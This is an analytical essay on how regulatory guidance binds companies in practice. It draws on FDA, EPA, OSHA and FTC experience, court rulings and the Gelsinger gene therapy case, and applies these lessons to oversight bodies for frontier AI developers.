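The need for permission seems to be an especially strong reason to follow guidance, because the same company can behave differently once it has that permission. A pesticide maker can't sell a new product until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. An EPA official told Parrillo that manufacturers do whatever the office asks before registration. Afterwards they can reply, "thanks, we're not interested", because most registrations are permanent and EPA can cancel one only through a lengthy proceeding. Paper mills also have some freedom to argue with EPA, because a mill that applies on time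 to renew its permit can keep using the old one until EPA decides.

Repeated contact with regulators gives banks a strong reason to follow guidance. Examiners visit every year or so, and a former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell examiners that something "was only guidance". Another interviewee, however, thought a bank would give up a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid antagonising its regulator, but might not give up one worth $100 million.

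### A sponsor's choice at FDA

The company with the liver treatment would rather rely on its data from a similar virus than run the animal biodistribution study that FDA recommends. Each month of delay costs the company $2 million, a figure invented for this example.

- The study costs $1.5 million. The company can run it alongside other work, so it delays the trial by only one month. Following the guidance therefore costs $3.5 million.
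- Skipping the study costs nothing if FDA accepts the company's reasons. If FDA orders a clinical hold, the company has to run the study after all and loses seven months, which costs $15.5 million.

Skipping what the guidance recommends is cheaper on average only if the chance of a clinical hold is below about 23 percent. A large company that trusts its data might take that chance. A start-up with six months of funding left probably wouldn't, because a seven-month delay could put it out of business.

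The 30-day deadline limits FDA's power to delay a company at this stage. The pressure to follow guidance is greater when a company designs the studies that will support its licence application. Those studies can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A former senior FDA official gave Parrillo two rules for getting approval: "first, find out what FDA wants" and then "do it and don't argue".

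The company could ask FDA about its alternative in advance. But another former official says FDA often replies that the company can go ahead and "it will be a review issue". The company then has to spend the money before it learns whether FDA will accept the result.

Some companies do argue against guidance. Richard Naples, chief regulatory officer of the device maker Becton Dickinson, said he sometimes asked to depart from one part of a guidance document. When he did, he prepared a scientific case and almost never brought a lawyer. At other times he followed the guidance and asked for a revision anonymously through a trade association.

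Naples may be unusual. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer, said that regulatory affairs staff, who manage a company's dealings with FDA, treat guidance as "the law" and see disagreement as failure. She also thought that FDA approves drugs based on the data, so companies exaggerated the value of good relations with it. Even if she is right about FDA, companies that fear displeasing it will bring it fewer arguments for better tests. This weakens the argument that guidance leaves companies free to use better methods.

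### An agency that companies can ignore

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has very little of this leverage. Employers don't need its approval to operate. Interviewees estimated that it had enough inspectors to visit each employer once every 70 to 140 years, and fines were often only $3,000 to $5,000. John Newquist, who worked there for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed OSHA guidance "not at all".

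Very large companies paid more attention to OSHA guidance. A consultant whose clients were nearly all Fortune 100 companies called its influence on them "pretty uniform and profound". But some of these companies knew more about safety than OSHA did, which made them more willing to question its advice. Other interviewees admitted that nobody had good data on compliance.

The Clean Water Act offers a neater comparison because officials use the same guidance in two settings. According to a lawyer at an environmental group, guidance may work almost as well as a regulation when landowners ask the Army Corps of Engineers whether they need a permit. It works much less well when EPA has to find and sue owners who never asked, because EPA must then build each case individually.

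### The same incentives at an AI developer

Parrillo did not study AI, but his four incentives help explain how much each body now overseeing frontier developers is likely to influence them.

| Incentive | FDA | CAISI | EU AI Office | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company needs permission | Strong | Absent | Absent before release, though the Commission can later withdraw a model | Absent |
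| Repeated dealings | Strong | Weak, because testing is by agreement | Present | Weak |
| Staff who favour compliance | Strong | Weak | Present | Present, but for the company's own promises |
| Punishment | Strong | Absent | Present | Present, but small for the largest developers |

CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, has the least leverage. A bank follows guidance partly so that examiners will forgive its mistakes, but CAISI has no violations to forgive. Developers may still value its technical help or the administration's goodwill. But the $100 million that might lead a bank to defy its regulator is little more than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year.

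A voluntary review can still put pressure on companies. According to Edward Rubin and Joanna Sax, FDA recommends a review of genetically modified food before sale and calls it voluntary, but companies hesitate to disobey such guidance even when they think it goes beyond the law. However, FDA can take food companies to court over unsafe food, and CAISI would need to borrow that kind of power from another part of government. Bank regulators already lend each other power. An interviewee described a regulator that refused to let a bank grow until the bank had settled its dispute with a different agency. Federal departments could similarly refuse to buy models from developers that ignored CAISI's advice.

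The EU AI Office comes closest to FDA. Signatories to the Code of Practice report to it on each model, and developers must defend any other methods they use, which gives them a good reason to treat the Code as the default. But the office's enforcement powers are new. Parrillo found that uncertain criteria put pressure on companies when an agency has shown it is willing to refuse, and that some severe penalties are too politically damaging to use. Developers may doubt that the Commission would take a popular model off the market.

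California's attorney general mainly holds developers to their own frameworks. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to make sure it does what its framework says, but it doesn't give them a reason to follow an agency's advice unless that advice is federal guidance on incident reporting that the state has designated and the developer has chosen to use.

Bad publicity may not add much to the penalties an AI developer faces for harming people. Parrillo reviews studies of share prices after news of alleged misconduct. When the victims were customers or investors, companies often lost far more market value than they eventually paid in penalties and damages, about seven times as much in accounting fraud cases. When the victims were outsiders, as with most pollution, the loss roughly equaled the penalties and damages. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt would be outsiders. A developer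 that lied about its safety tests might lose more, because it would also have deceived its customers and investors.

It is harder to judge whether safety staff at AI developers would support the guidance. The internal teams that the White House accord asks for could become allies of whoever writes it. But researchers who know more than the agency may be as willing to disagree with it as safety experts at large employers are to disagree with OSHA.

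### Guidance that binds in practice

If companies have little choice but to follow guidance, an agency can in effect make a binding rule without the usual public comment and with little chance of court review. Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, has made this criticism of FDA for years. The subtitle of Noah's *Guidance Gone Wild?* (2015) calls FDA's reliance on guidance a "regrettable retreat" from making regulations. In *Governance by the Backdoor* (2014), Noah recalled accusations from the 1990s that FDA retaliated against companies that resisted its demands. Noah argued that companies give in because they believe FDA retaliates, whether or not it does.

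FDA takes comments on its most important guidance. But according to the abstract reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013), Noah also questioned whether a final document that binds nobody has more authority than a draft. Parrillo's interviews suggest that it often doesn't. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval almost always follow FDA's drafts. Companies may therefore change their studies before FDA has read the comments.

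The usual argument against requiring more procedure for guidance is that it would remove the speed that makes guidance useful. By the estimates Parrillo cites, agencies produce 20 to 200 times as many pages of guidance as of regulations, and they could not put all of it through notice and comment. A better argument, at least for FDA, is that the pressure to comply comes from its power to refuse approval. If FDA stopped publishing guidance, companies would still try to do what its reviewers wanted, but they would have to guess what that was, and companies that employ former FDA staff would probably guess best.

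That reply doesn't justify refusing every alternative. Parrillo found that officials often refuse because competitors demand equal treatment and because each exception takes time to assess. He suggests that agencies publish their reasons for each exception and apply the same reasoning to similar cases. This would be fairer but would take more staff.

### Where the courts draw the line

US courts let agencies skip notice and comment for guidance but not for binding rules, so the courts have to decide whether a document is guidance or a binding rule. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered FDA's limit of 20 parts per billion in corn for aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould. FDA had set the limit without notice and comment and called it a non-binding enforcement policy.

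The court asked whether the limit imposed present obligations and whether FDA remained genuinely free to decide each case. FDA had written that food above such a limit "will be deemed to be adulterated", and it required producers to obtain exceptions. FDA still had to prove in court that the corn was adulterated, so the limit didn't fully bind producers. But FDA conceded that it would struggle to justify prosecuting anyone whose corn was below the limit. The court concluded that FDA had bound itself, and struck down the limit. A court could strike down an AI agency's guidance for the same reason if the agency promised to leave alone every model that scored below a set danger threshold.

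Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point. He would have asked only whether the limit had the force of law in later proceedings, and it did not. The majority stressed that agencies could still write guidelines if they did not treat them as binding.

Thirteen years later, in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a 19-page EPA document on monitoring air pollution. In it, EPA told state officials to review the monitoring in existing standards and require more where it was inadequate. Companies complained that states were insisting on continuous smoke monitors even where the standard called for a trained observer to check the smoke by eye. EPA pointed to a closing paragraph saying the document was only guidance. The court dismissed that paragraph as "boilerplate" and said of the rest, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates."

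Under this decision, guidance is binding in practice if, for example, an agency bases enforcement on it or leads companies to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. EPA had in effect amended its regulation, which it could not do without following the procedure for amending regulations.

Taken literally, that test might threaten much of FDA's guidance, because companies believe that departing from it puts their applications at risk. But Parrillo found that courts look mainly at an agency's wording and almost never strike down guidance for rigid application alone. FDA now avoids mandatory language, so a challenger would have to prove how FDA reviewers behave. A company with an application pending also has good reason not to sue. The D.C. Circuit (2019) admitted that "predictable answers have eluded courts and commentators". The D.C. Circuit (2020) declined to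 review another EPA guidance document because the document determined no rights or obligations and had no direct legal consequences.

In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency that can issue an interpretation without notice and comment can also revise it without them, unless another statute requires more. This matters to anyone who wants guidance that changes often. The Labor Department had twice changed its position on whether mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. The Supreme Court rejected the D.C. Circuit's view that the department needed notice and comment before it could reverse a settled interpretation of its own regulation. It added that the tradeoff for this convenience is that such interpretations lack the force of law.

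### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on guidance. Trump issued an order restricting it in his first term, and Biden revoked that order on his first day in office, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issued a new one, and counted guidance documents as rules. The next month Attorney General Pam Bondi restored a 2017 Justice Department policy against using guidance to coerce people outside the government.

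These changes have not satisfied the critics. The Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026) complained in May that agencies still used guidance to avoid the process of making regulations. FDA has also announced policy in journal articles, without public comment. The International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* warns that this may break the 1997 law behind FDA's guidance procedure.

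### What guidance can do without approval power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers mainly by suing companies, and its experience suggests what an agency like CAISI could expect. David Vladeck, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Parrillo that guidance could not stop dishonest debt-settlement firms. The FTC sued about 25 of them and had to prove each case separately, while many others kept operating. The scams declined only after the FTC issued a binding rule that made cases quick to bring.

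Guidance did little to raise standards at reputable companies either. Vladeck recalled one success, in 2009, when the FTC explained how its standards for product endorsements applied to social media. But companies had already accepted those standards before social media disrupted them, and the guidance only restored them.

CAISI should therefore be able to persuade more developers to run safety tests that are cheap or that most leading developers already run. It could also help a developer that wants to be careful but doesn't know which test to choose. More frequent contact would probably increase its influence. Federal inspectors visit each mine four times a year, and a former official said that mine operators received guidance "all the time" and accepted it as part of normal business. But mine inspectors enforce binding rules. If CAISI advised a developer to delay a valuable launch by six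 weeks for another test, the developer would probably refuse unless the AI Office or a large customer also insisted on it.

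## What failed in the Gelsinger case

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) needed FDA's permission to test a gene therapy on volunteers. By Parrillo's reasoning, that gave them a strong incentive to do what FDA wanted. FDA nevertheless found that they had broken safety rules in their own trial plan, and it discovered most of the violations only after a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, had died. Officials then checked similar trials elsewhere and found that NIH had never received most of the required reports of deaths and injuries.

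### A safety trial with six doses

The trial tested a gene therapy for deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. About half of the babies with the severe form die within a month. People with a milder form can usually control it with a low-protein diet and drugs. The Penn team put a working copy of the OTC gene into an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, which they had altered so it could not reproduce. They infused the virus into the artery that supplies the liver.

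Steinbrook explains in the textbook chapter *The Gelsinger Case* that the trial was meant to find a safe dose, so the volunteers could not expect to benefit. Its leaders were Steven Raper, a surgeon, and Mark Batshaw, who had helped invent the standard drug treatment. James Wilson, who ran Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and had worked on the vector, was the trial's sponsor.

The team planned to treat 18 people in groups of three, according to NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999). Each group would receive roughly three times the dose of the group before it, rising from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight to 600 billion. FDA later had the team add a fourth patient to the fourth group, so Gelsinger, the 18th patient, was only the second to receive the highest dose.

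The team chose adults with mild disease because they could consent for themselves, and because side effects would be hard to recognise in a baby who was already dying. But the adults had far less to gain than the babies and more to lose.

Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, had recovered from a coma caused by excess ammonia in December 1998, and his disease was generally under control in 1999. He received the infusion on September 13. About 18 hours later he was jaundiced and confused, and by the second evening he was essentially comatose. His lungs and other organs then failed, and he died on September 17. The investigators later concluded that his immune system had reacted overwhelmingly to the virus.

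None of the other 17 patients had reacted as Gelsinger did. The first person to receive the highest dose had only temporary symptoms and abnormal blood results. Monkeys given about 17 times Gelsinger's dose per kilogram had developed liver failure and a dangerous clotting disorder, but at his dose, monkeys had shown only minor effects on the liver.

### What FDA found

FDA stopped the trial at once. More than ten weeks after the death, it began an inspection of the institute's records that lasted until January 19, 2000. Two days later it suspended eight of the institute's INDs, which covered five active trials, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *University's Statement in Response to FDA Action* (2000).

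That November FDA started proceedings to bar Wilson from receiving experimental medicines. FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) listed six groups of violations. Wilson replied in March 2001. FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) kept five of the groups and dropped the one about incomplete patient records.

The most serious charge concerned the trial's stopping rule. The team had promised in the protocol, the trial's written plan, to halt the study if "a single patient" had a toxic reaction of Grade III or higher. In 2000 FDA listed five patients who had Grade III reactions with no other explanation, and the team had not halted the study after any of them. By 2002 FDA had narrowed the list to two patients with raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. It acknowledged that the team had told it about some earlier Grade III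 reactions and had received permission to continue.

The team had also revised the section containing the stopping rule in July 1998, the month after one patient had a Grade III liver reaction. The FDA held Wilson to the old version because he had never submitted the new one. California's SB 53 is more lenient with AI developers who rewrite their own frameworks than the FDA was with Wilson.

FDA also found that the team had treated people who did not qualify. The protocol required a blood ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre, and a normal level is 15 to 35. Gelsinger's was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. In 1997 the team had raised the limit from 50 to 70, but it left the change out of the list of modifications it gave Penn's review board. The team also treated another patient who had too many antibodies against the virus, about two weeks after FDA had refused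 to drop the antibody limit.

The review boards at Penn and at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which had to approve the trial and keep it under review, received misleading reports. In 1997 Wilson told Penn's board that none of the first three patients had suffered adverse effects, though all three had. On August 9, 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, he wrote that "no serious adverse effects have occurred as a result of this study", but FDA counted six patients who had had Grade III reactions since the previous year's report.

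Volunteers also gave consent without important information. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had developed the clotting disorder at higher doses, or that most patients had significant periods of chills, nausea and vomiting. In 1996 FDA asked Wilson to tell volunteers not to donate blood, eggs or sperm. Wilson said in writing that he had added this to the form, but he never did.

### How Penn and Wilson replied

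"There's no question that there were breaches," Richard Tannen, a senior vice dean at Penn, said in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn denies major lapses in gene study* (2000). But he did not believe that any of them had led to Gelsinger's death.

The institute's 28-page reply, which Penn summarised in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA* (2000), made the same distinction. The institute admitted that in January 1999 it had given FDA toxicity data on two patients that were due the previous October and November. It said no one had shown a causal link between Gelsinger's ammonia level and his death, and pointed out that FDA had not asserted one. FDA rejected the reply and extended the suspension of the institute's trials, as BioCentury reported in March 2000.

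The institute was probably right that nobody had shown a medical link, but that doesn't excuse the breach. If the team had applied the ammonia limit on the day, Gelsinger would not have received the infusion, whatever part ammonia played in his death. The effect of obeying the stopping rule is less certain. According to the institute, FDA had the late toxicity data for more than six months before it let the trial proceed to the highest dose in August 1999. If so, FDA might also have allowed the trial to resume after a proper halt.

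The institute and FDA also disagreed about the monkeys. The institute said two of the three had received a vector for a different disease and the third had only a mild illness. FDA said the third monkey had received the same vector as the patients and had developed symptoms of the clotting disorder within two days. According to FDA, Wilson had conceded by March 2001 that the consent form should have mentioned the clotting disorder, the common side effects and the warning about donating blood.

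Wilson described himself as the trial's sponsor and said that he had delegated much of the work with patients to others. FDA replied that he had also signed its form as an investigator, which made him responsible for all of that work.

### The settlement

Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled six weeks later for an undisclosed sum. The federal case took until February 2005. The Justice Department's announcement, reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), gives these payments:

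| Institution | Payment to the government |
|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | $517,496 |
| Children's National Medical Center, Batshaw's employer | $514,622 |
| Total | $1,032,118 |

Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) gives Penn's payment as $514,000, which appears to be the other hospital's figure. Genovo, a company Wilson had co-founded, had been giving Penn's institute more than $4 million a year. Penn's payment was less than seven weeks' worth of that funding.

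Wilson agreed not to sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years, to take training, and to do any clinical research under supervision for three years. Batshaw and Raper accepted lighter restrictions for three years. Neither the three men nor their institutions admitted the allegations. The settlement also ended FDA's proceedings against Wilson, so the agency never decided whether to disqualify him.

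FDA could stop research much faster than it could punish a researcher. It suspended the institute's INDs two days after the inspection ended, but the dispute over Wilson lasted more than four years.

### Which norms the team broke

FDA's two letters cite only violations of federal regulations, not departures from guidance. A regulation requires investigators to follow their protocol, so the team's own stopping rule and entry limits were legally binding. A frontier safety framework under SB 53 similarly binds the developer that writes it.

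| What went wrong | Norm | Force behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing after Grade III reactions; treating patients who did not qualify | The trial's protocol, through FDA regulations | Clinical hold, disqualification |
| Misleading the review boards; leaving risks out of the consent form | FDA regulations | The same |
| Treating a male patient second in his group | An agreement with FDA by telephone | FDA treated it as binding |
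| Not telling RAC about a new route of infusion | A condition of RAC's approval | Loss of NIH funding |
| Not reporting serious adverse events to NIH, mostly in other trials | NIH Guidelines | Loss of NIH funding |
| Enrolling adults with mild disease | Doubts of some RAC members | None, and RAC approved the trial |
| Wilson's and Penn's shares in Genovo | No ban; Penn managed the conflict | Penn's own committee |
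| Failing to foresee the immune reaction | None | None |

The agreement about male patients shows how advice can become an obligation. In December 1996 FDA asked Wilson to treat at most one man in each group, and to treat him third, because the disease can be more dangerous in men. Wilson agreed and recorded the request in a memo. Gelsinger was treated second in his group, and FDA called this a violation. Raper told RAC, however, that from the fifth group onward FDA had allowed a man to be treated second. FDA repeated its charge in 2002 without mentioning any such permission.

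When RAC considered the trial in December 1995, some members questioned whether it was safe to give so much virus to people with mild disease. Their doubts about the choice of patients are the closest the case comes to unheeded advice, but the investigators didn't ignore RAC on this point. RAC still had the power to refuse approval, and it approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

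The university was mostly responsible for managing the financial conflict of interest. Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of Genovo, Penn owned 3.2 percent, and the company had the right to market Wilson's discoveries. In 1995 a Penn committee let the arrangement continue on conditions, including that Wilson's shares carry no votes. The consent form disclosed the interests in one sentence but did not give their size. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson's share of the deal was worth about $13.5 million, although the price later fell. NIH automatically learned only that a university had found and resolved such a conflict, not the details. Steinbrook found no evidence that money was connected to Gelsinger's death.

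Better guidance might have helped with the conflict of interest, and perhaps with the choice of patients. It would probably not have helped with the stopping rule or the ammonia limit, because the team had written both and knew what they required. The trial lacked anyone outside the team to check the patients' results against the protocol as they came in.

### Whether RAC knew about the route

According to many accounts of the case, the team changed the route of infusion without telling RAC, and RAC's minutes confirm this. The team had first proposed to infuse the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. RAC members objected, and in December 1995 RAC approved the trial on condition that the team give the virus through a vein.

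The team and FDA later agreed to return to delivering the virus through the artery. They reasoned that the virus would travel to the liver anyway, so it was safer to put it there directly and limit its spread elsewhere. Steinbrook reports that FDA requested the change. In December 1999 Wilson told RAC that failing to inform the committee had been an oversight, and Batshaw apologised.

FDA knew about the route and agreed to it, so the team did not hide it from every regulator. But RAC's members never had the chance to defend their condition in public. It isn't clear that they would have been right. An NIH report later suggested that the large dose had quickly saturated the liver and spilled into the rest of the body, but that does not show that an infusion through a vein would have been safer.

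The team had treated its first three patients by August 1997, when RAC could still approve or reject novel trials, so RAC's later loss of power doesn't explain the silence either.

### Of 691 serious adverse events, 39 reported on time

Researchers covered by the NIH Guidelines had to report every serious adverse event to NIH immediately. NIH learned of Gelsinger's death on September 20, the Monday after he died, and RAC's chair later praised the Penn team for acting promptly. In October NIH asked roughly 70 investigators who used the same or a similar method for their safety data, and overdue reports began to arrive.

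NIH eventually counted 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 (5.6 percent) as the Guidelines required. NIH had never seen the other 652. According to The Cancer Letter's *Republican Contenders Slam FDA Decision* (2000), the events came from 93 trials that used adenoviruses, a quarter of the 372 gene therapy trials then registered with NIH. Distillations dates the events to the seven years before Gelsinger's death, roughly 1992 to 1999. It also describes them as 691 volunteers who died or fell ill, but NIH counted events, and one patient can have several.

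A serious adverse event counts whether or not the treatment caused it, and many of the patients were already gravely ill, so the 691 events were not necessarily injuries caused by gene therapy. In one trial, three of the first six participants died and a seventh became seriously ill before the trial was suspended in June 1999. All had terminal cancer, which may well explain the deaths, but NIH had not heard about the deaths and so could not compare them with those in other trials. Each trial had only a few patients, so a pattern might be visible only across many trials.

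Some researchers said they had not reported because they thought the duty had ended when NIH lost its power to approve trials, according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, which summarised a Washington Post investigation. That is a weak excuse, because NIH stated the duty in every approval letter. Others admitted that public reports of deaths could frighten a company's investors. Some had sent reports to NIH but marked them confidential.

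FDA's binding rule seems to have worked better than the conditions attached to grants. Jay Siegel, an FDA official, told RAC in March 2000 that FDA had received all the necessary reports in time, according to Lisa Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because FDA asked for much less. Sponsors had to report an unexpected death or life-threatening event linked to the product within seven days, and other serious, unexpected events linked to it within 15. They could leave the rest for an annual report. Siegel was also judging his own agency's system, and Penn had already admitted sending FDA some toxicity data months late.

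NIH could have withheld money from institutions that broke its Guidelines, but that threat had little effect while NIH didn't know which reports were missing. In February 2000, NIH officials called the past noncompliance unacceptable and planned to examine the records of more than 400 trials, California Healthline reported.

### How RAC lost its power

In response to the death, NIH's director appointed a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public. Its report, NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), traces how NIH had reduced RAC's role:

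| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By 1995 | RAC had recommended approval of 113 protocols |
| April 1995 | RAC stopped reviewing trials that were not novel |
| December 1996 | NIH began a quick check of every protocol, and only those raising novel issues went to full public review |
| October 1997 | RAC lost the power to approve any trial |
| 2000 | RAC selected about 10 percent of protocols for public review |

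NIH made these changes because early trials had gone reasonably well, the number of protocols was growing fast, and RAC was repeating much of FDA's work. Supporters of flexible guidance want this kind of revision. But some of the 652 unreported events may date from before 1995. If so, NIH relaxed its review partly because it didn't know about them.

By 2000 an investigator could enrol patients as soon as an IND was in effect and two local committees had agreed. These were the review board, which protects patients, and the biosafety committee, which checks the handling of potentially hazardous biological material. Investigators covered by the NIH Guidelines still had to submit their protocols to NIH, but they could begin treating patients before RAC had discussed the trial or even seen it. RAC might then publicly criticise a design that doctors were already using on patients.

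The working group thought RAC's loss of approval power had probably done harm. RAC could no longer set policy by deciding which trials were acceptable, membership had become less attractive, and researchers had received the message that its recommendations were unimportant. But RAC could still make facts public. Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the Penn doctors until he attended RAC's public meeting in December 1999. He learned there that the treatment had never been shown to work in people, and he later sued.

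### Why FDA couldn't share what it knew

FDA knew much more about the trials than NIH did, but the law required FDA to keep the information in an IND confidential because it might contain trade secrets. FDA could publish the information only if the sponsor agreed or the commissioner decided that the public needed it. Even after Gelsinger's death became national news, the commissioner had to sign a special determination before FDA could release summary data from the trial. Commissioner Henney signed it on December 1, a week before RAC's meeting (Henney 1999, *Disclosure of Information*).

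The secrecy was partial. After Gelsinger's death, FDA contacted the sponsors of trials that put adenoviruses into patients' blood vessels, warned them, and asked about similar reactions. In October 1999 it stopped two other trials. But a researcher planning a new trial, or a patient deciding whether to join one, could not look through FDA's files.

FDA began notifying NIH of serious adverse events in November 1999, but NIH had to keep those notifications confidential too, and could publish the details only if it got them from the investigator. NIH could discuss a trial in public but had to leave any decision to stop it to FDA, which could say little publicly about its reasons. When researchers failed to report to NIH, the only system designed to spread the information had almost none that it could release.

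### What the working group recommended

NIH had asked the group to consider giving RAC back its power to approve novel trials. The group recommended something milder. When it pressed RAC's members, they said they mainly wanted to make sure that no patient entered a novel trial before RAC had reviewed it. The group agreed unanimously and proposed this process:

1. The investigator sends the protocol to NIH and the local committees at the same time.
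2. If the protocol is not novel, the local biosafety committee can approve it without waiting for a RAC discussion.
3. If it is novel, RAC discusses it in public and sends its recommendations to the investigator, the local committees and FDA.
4. The investigator answers in writing, and must explain in detail any decision not to follow the recommendations.
5. Only then can the biosafety committee approve the trial.

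RAC's advice would stay non-binding, but investigators at institutions covered by the NIH Guidelines would have to wait for it and respond to it. An AI agency could use the same arrangement if a law required developers to wait for its comments before releasing a model. This arrangement would put less pressure on developers than a veto, and the agency could change its advice from one model to the next. It would probably not have saved Gelsinger, because RAC had approved his trial well before the first patient enrolled.

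The group disagreed about how researchers should report serious adverse events. Some members wanted reports to go only to FDA, arguing that a second set caused confusion and did little for safety. Most wanted NIH to keep receiving them because FDA could not make them public. A majority also wanted the two agencies to adopt the same definitions and deadlines. They wanted a standing panel to look for patterns across trials and present its findings to RAC in public every year, and they wanted experts to interpret the data before anyone published it. The group noted that FDA was working on a rule to disclose more, and urged the agency to finish it quickly.

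Three members, Bob Roehr, Debra Lappin and Ruth Macklin, preferred to risk protecting patients "too much". They supported the majority's recommendations but also wanted researchers to report every serious adverse event electronically in real time, whether or not they thought the treatment had caused it. They wanted the government to then publish the data, without patients' names, as soon as it reasonably could.

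The objections to such broad reporting were practical. At RAC's meeting in March 2000, M. Louise Markert of Duke University said that very sick patients have innumerable adverse events, and that reporting expected ones immediately would be a great burden. Estuardo Aguilar-Cordova of Baylor College of Medicine added that "data isn't equivalent to information", and that RAC lacked the staff and expertise to interpret the data. Both objections seem fair, but they are stronger arguments against immediate reporting than against collecting the data. Investigators could send routine events in batches, and the proposed panel could analyze them.

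The agencies carried out some of this. They inspected more trials, and in 2004 opened a public database of gene therapy trials through which investigators could also report adverse events. But Steinbrook found that by 2007 Gelsinger's death had led to no new federal statute or regulation to protect research volunteers, whereas Cortez expects a tragedy to push agencies into firmer regulation.

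## How fast guidance and rules have been changed

By 2007 Gelsinger's death had led to no new federal statute or regulation, which fits the claim that binding rules can't keep up with a new technology. The gene therapy record since 2002 only partly supports the other claim made by supporters of guidance, that guidance can keep up. FDA has responded to new dangers within weeks by issuing clinical holds, which are binding orders under an existing regulation. Its published guidance on the same dangers took years.

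### Leukaemia after gene therapy

Alain Fischer's team at the Necker Hospital in Paris treated 11 children born without a working immune system. Without treatment, such children die of infections in their first year. The team used a retrovirus, a type of virus that inserts its genetic material into a cell's DNA, to add the missing gene to the children's blood stem cells. Nine of the 11 did well enough to leave hospital and live fairly normally. But one developed a condition like leukaemia in August 2002, and a second case followed within months. In both children the new gene had apparently disturbed a neighbouring gene involved in cancer.

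FDA did not regulate the French trial, so it relied on Fischer to report what had happened. It learned of the second case on December 20, 2002, according to Science (2003). On January 14, 25 days later, it put a clinical hold on all US trials that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells. Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003) reprints FDA's announcement and a Washington Post report in which FDA official Philip Noguchi counted 27 such trials. After the first case, FDA had stopped only the three US trials that most resembled the French one.

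FDA had found no leukaemia caused by gene therapy in the reports from US trials. It acted anyway because, as Noguchi said, "there are things going on here that we really don't understand." It offered to consider exceptions for patients with fatal or life-threatening diseases and no good alternative, if the sponsor told the patients about the two cases and monitored them for leukaemia. FDA eased the restrictions later that year, according to the Institute of Medicine.

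FDA's advice to monitor patients for 15 years predates the leukaemia cases. FDA's *Gene Therapy Clinical Trials* (2006) explains that the agency already considered retroviruses the riskiest vectors because of a cancer in an animal study. FDA consulted outside advisers three times between November 2000 and October 2001. From 2001 it typically advised sponsors to examine patients every year for five years and then contact them every year for another ten. It gave this advice to sponsors directly, years before it published a general document.

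Publishing the guidance took much longer. At a workshop in June 2004, researchers complained that FDA recommended the same follow-up for every product, whatever its risk. The agency announced a draft in August 2005 (*Draft Guidance for Industry on Gene Therapy Clinical Trials*, 2005) and issued the final version in November 2006, more than four years after the first leukaemia. In the final version, follow-up depended on the vector. FDA asked sponsors whether the vector stays in the body, inserts itself into the patient's DNA, or can lie dormant and reactivate. It expected follow-up for retroviruses and herpesviruses, but generally not for adenoviruses or adeno-associated viruses (AAV).

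For vectors that insert themselves into a patient's DNA, FDA recommended testing the patient's cells at least every six months for five years, then yearly for ten more years or until the vector was undetectable. If the descendants of a single altered cell began to dominate, which raises the risk of cancer, FDA recommended that the sponsor test again within three months.

FDA also told sponsors what would happen if they ignored its non-binding advice. A trial that posed long-term risks and had no follow-up would expose patients to "an unreasonable and significant risk", which is a ground for a clinical hold. In several places FDA even wrote that it "would require" follow-up.

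The next version, FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products*, appeared in January 2020, more than 13 years later. It added up to 15 years of follow-up for genome editing, which changes a patient's DNA at a chosen place, and up to five years for AAV. By then researchers had redesigned retroviral vectors to make them less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. Eisenman, Debold and Riddle write in *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* (2021) that researchers also added safeguards that FDA guidance recommended. The guidance probably helped, but after the French trial, vector designers had good reason to avoid causing leukaemia even without it.

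### A tumour found four years after treatment

The follow-up period for AAV became important in January 2026. Regenxbio, a US company, was testing RGX-111, an AAV therapy for a rare inherited disease that damages the brain. Researchers found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. The child was still within the follow-up period recommended by the 2020 guidance, but a sponsor using the 2006 version might not have planned any follow-up.

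FDA placed RGX-111 and RGX-121 on hold on January 28. According to BioPharma Dive, it included RGX-121 because of the therapies' similarities and "shared risk between the clinical studies". Regenxbio said it was surprised. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rejects Regenxbio’s rare disease gene therapy* reports that nobody had shown that RGX-111 caused the tumour, and that RGX-121 had a good safety record in more than 30 patients.

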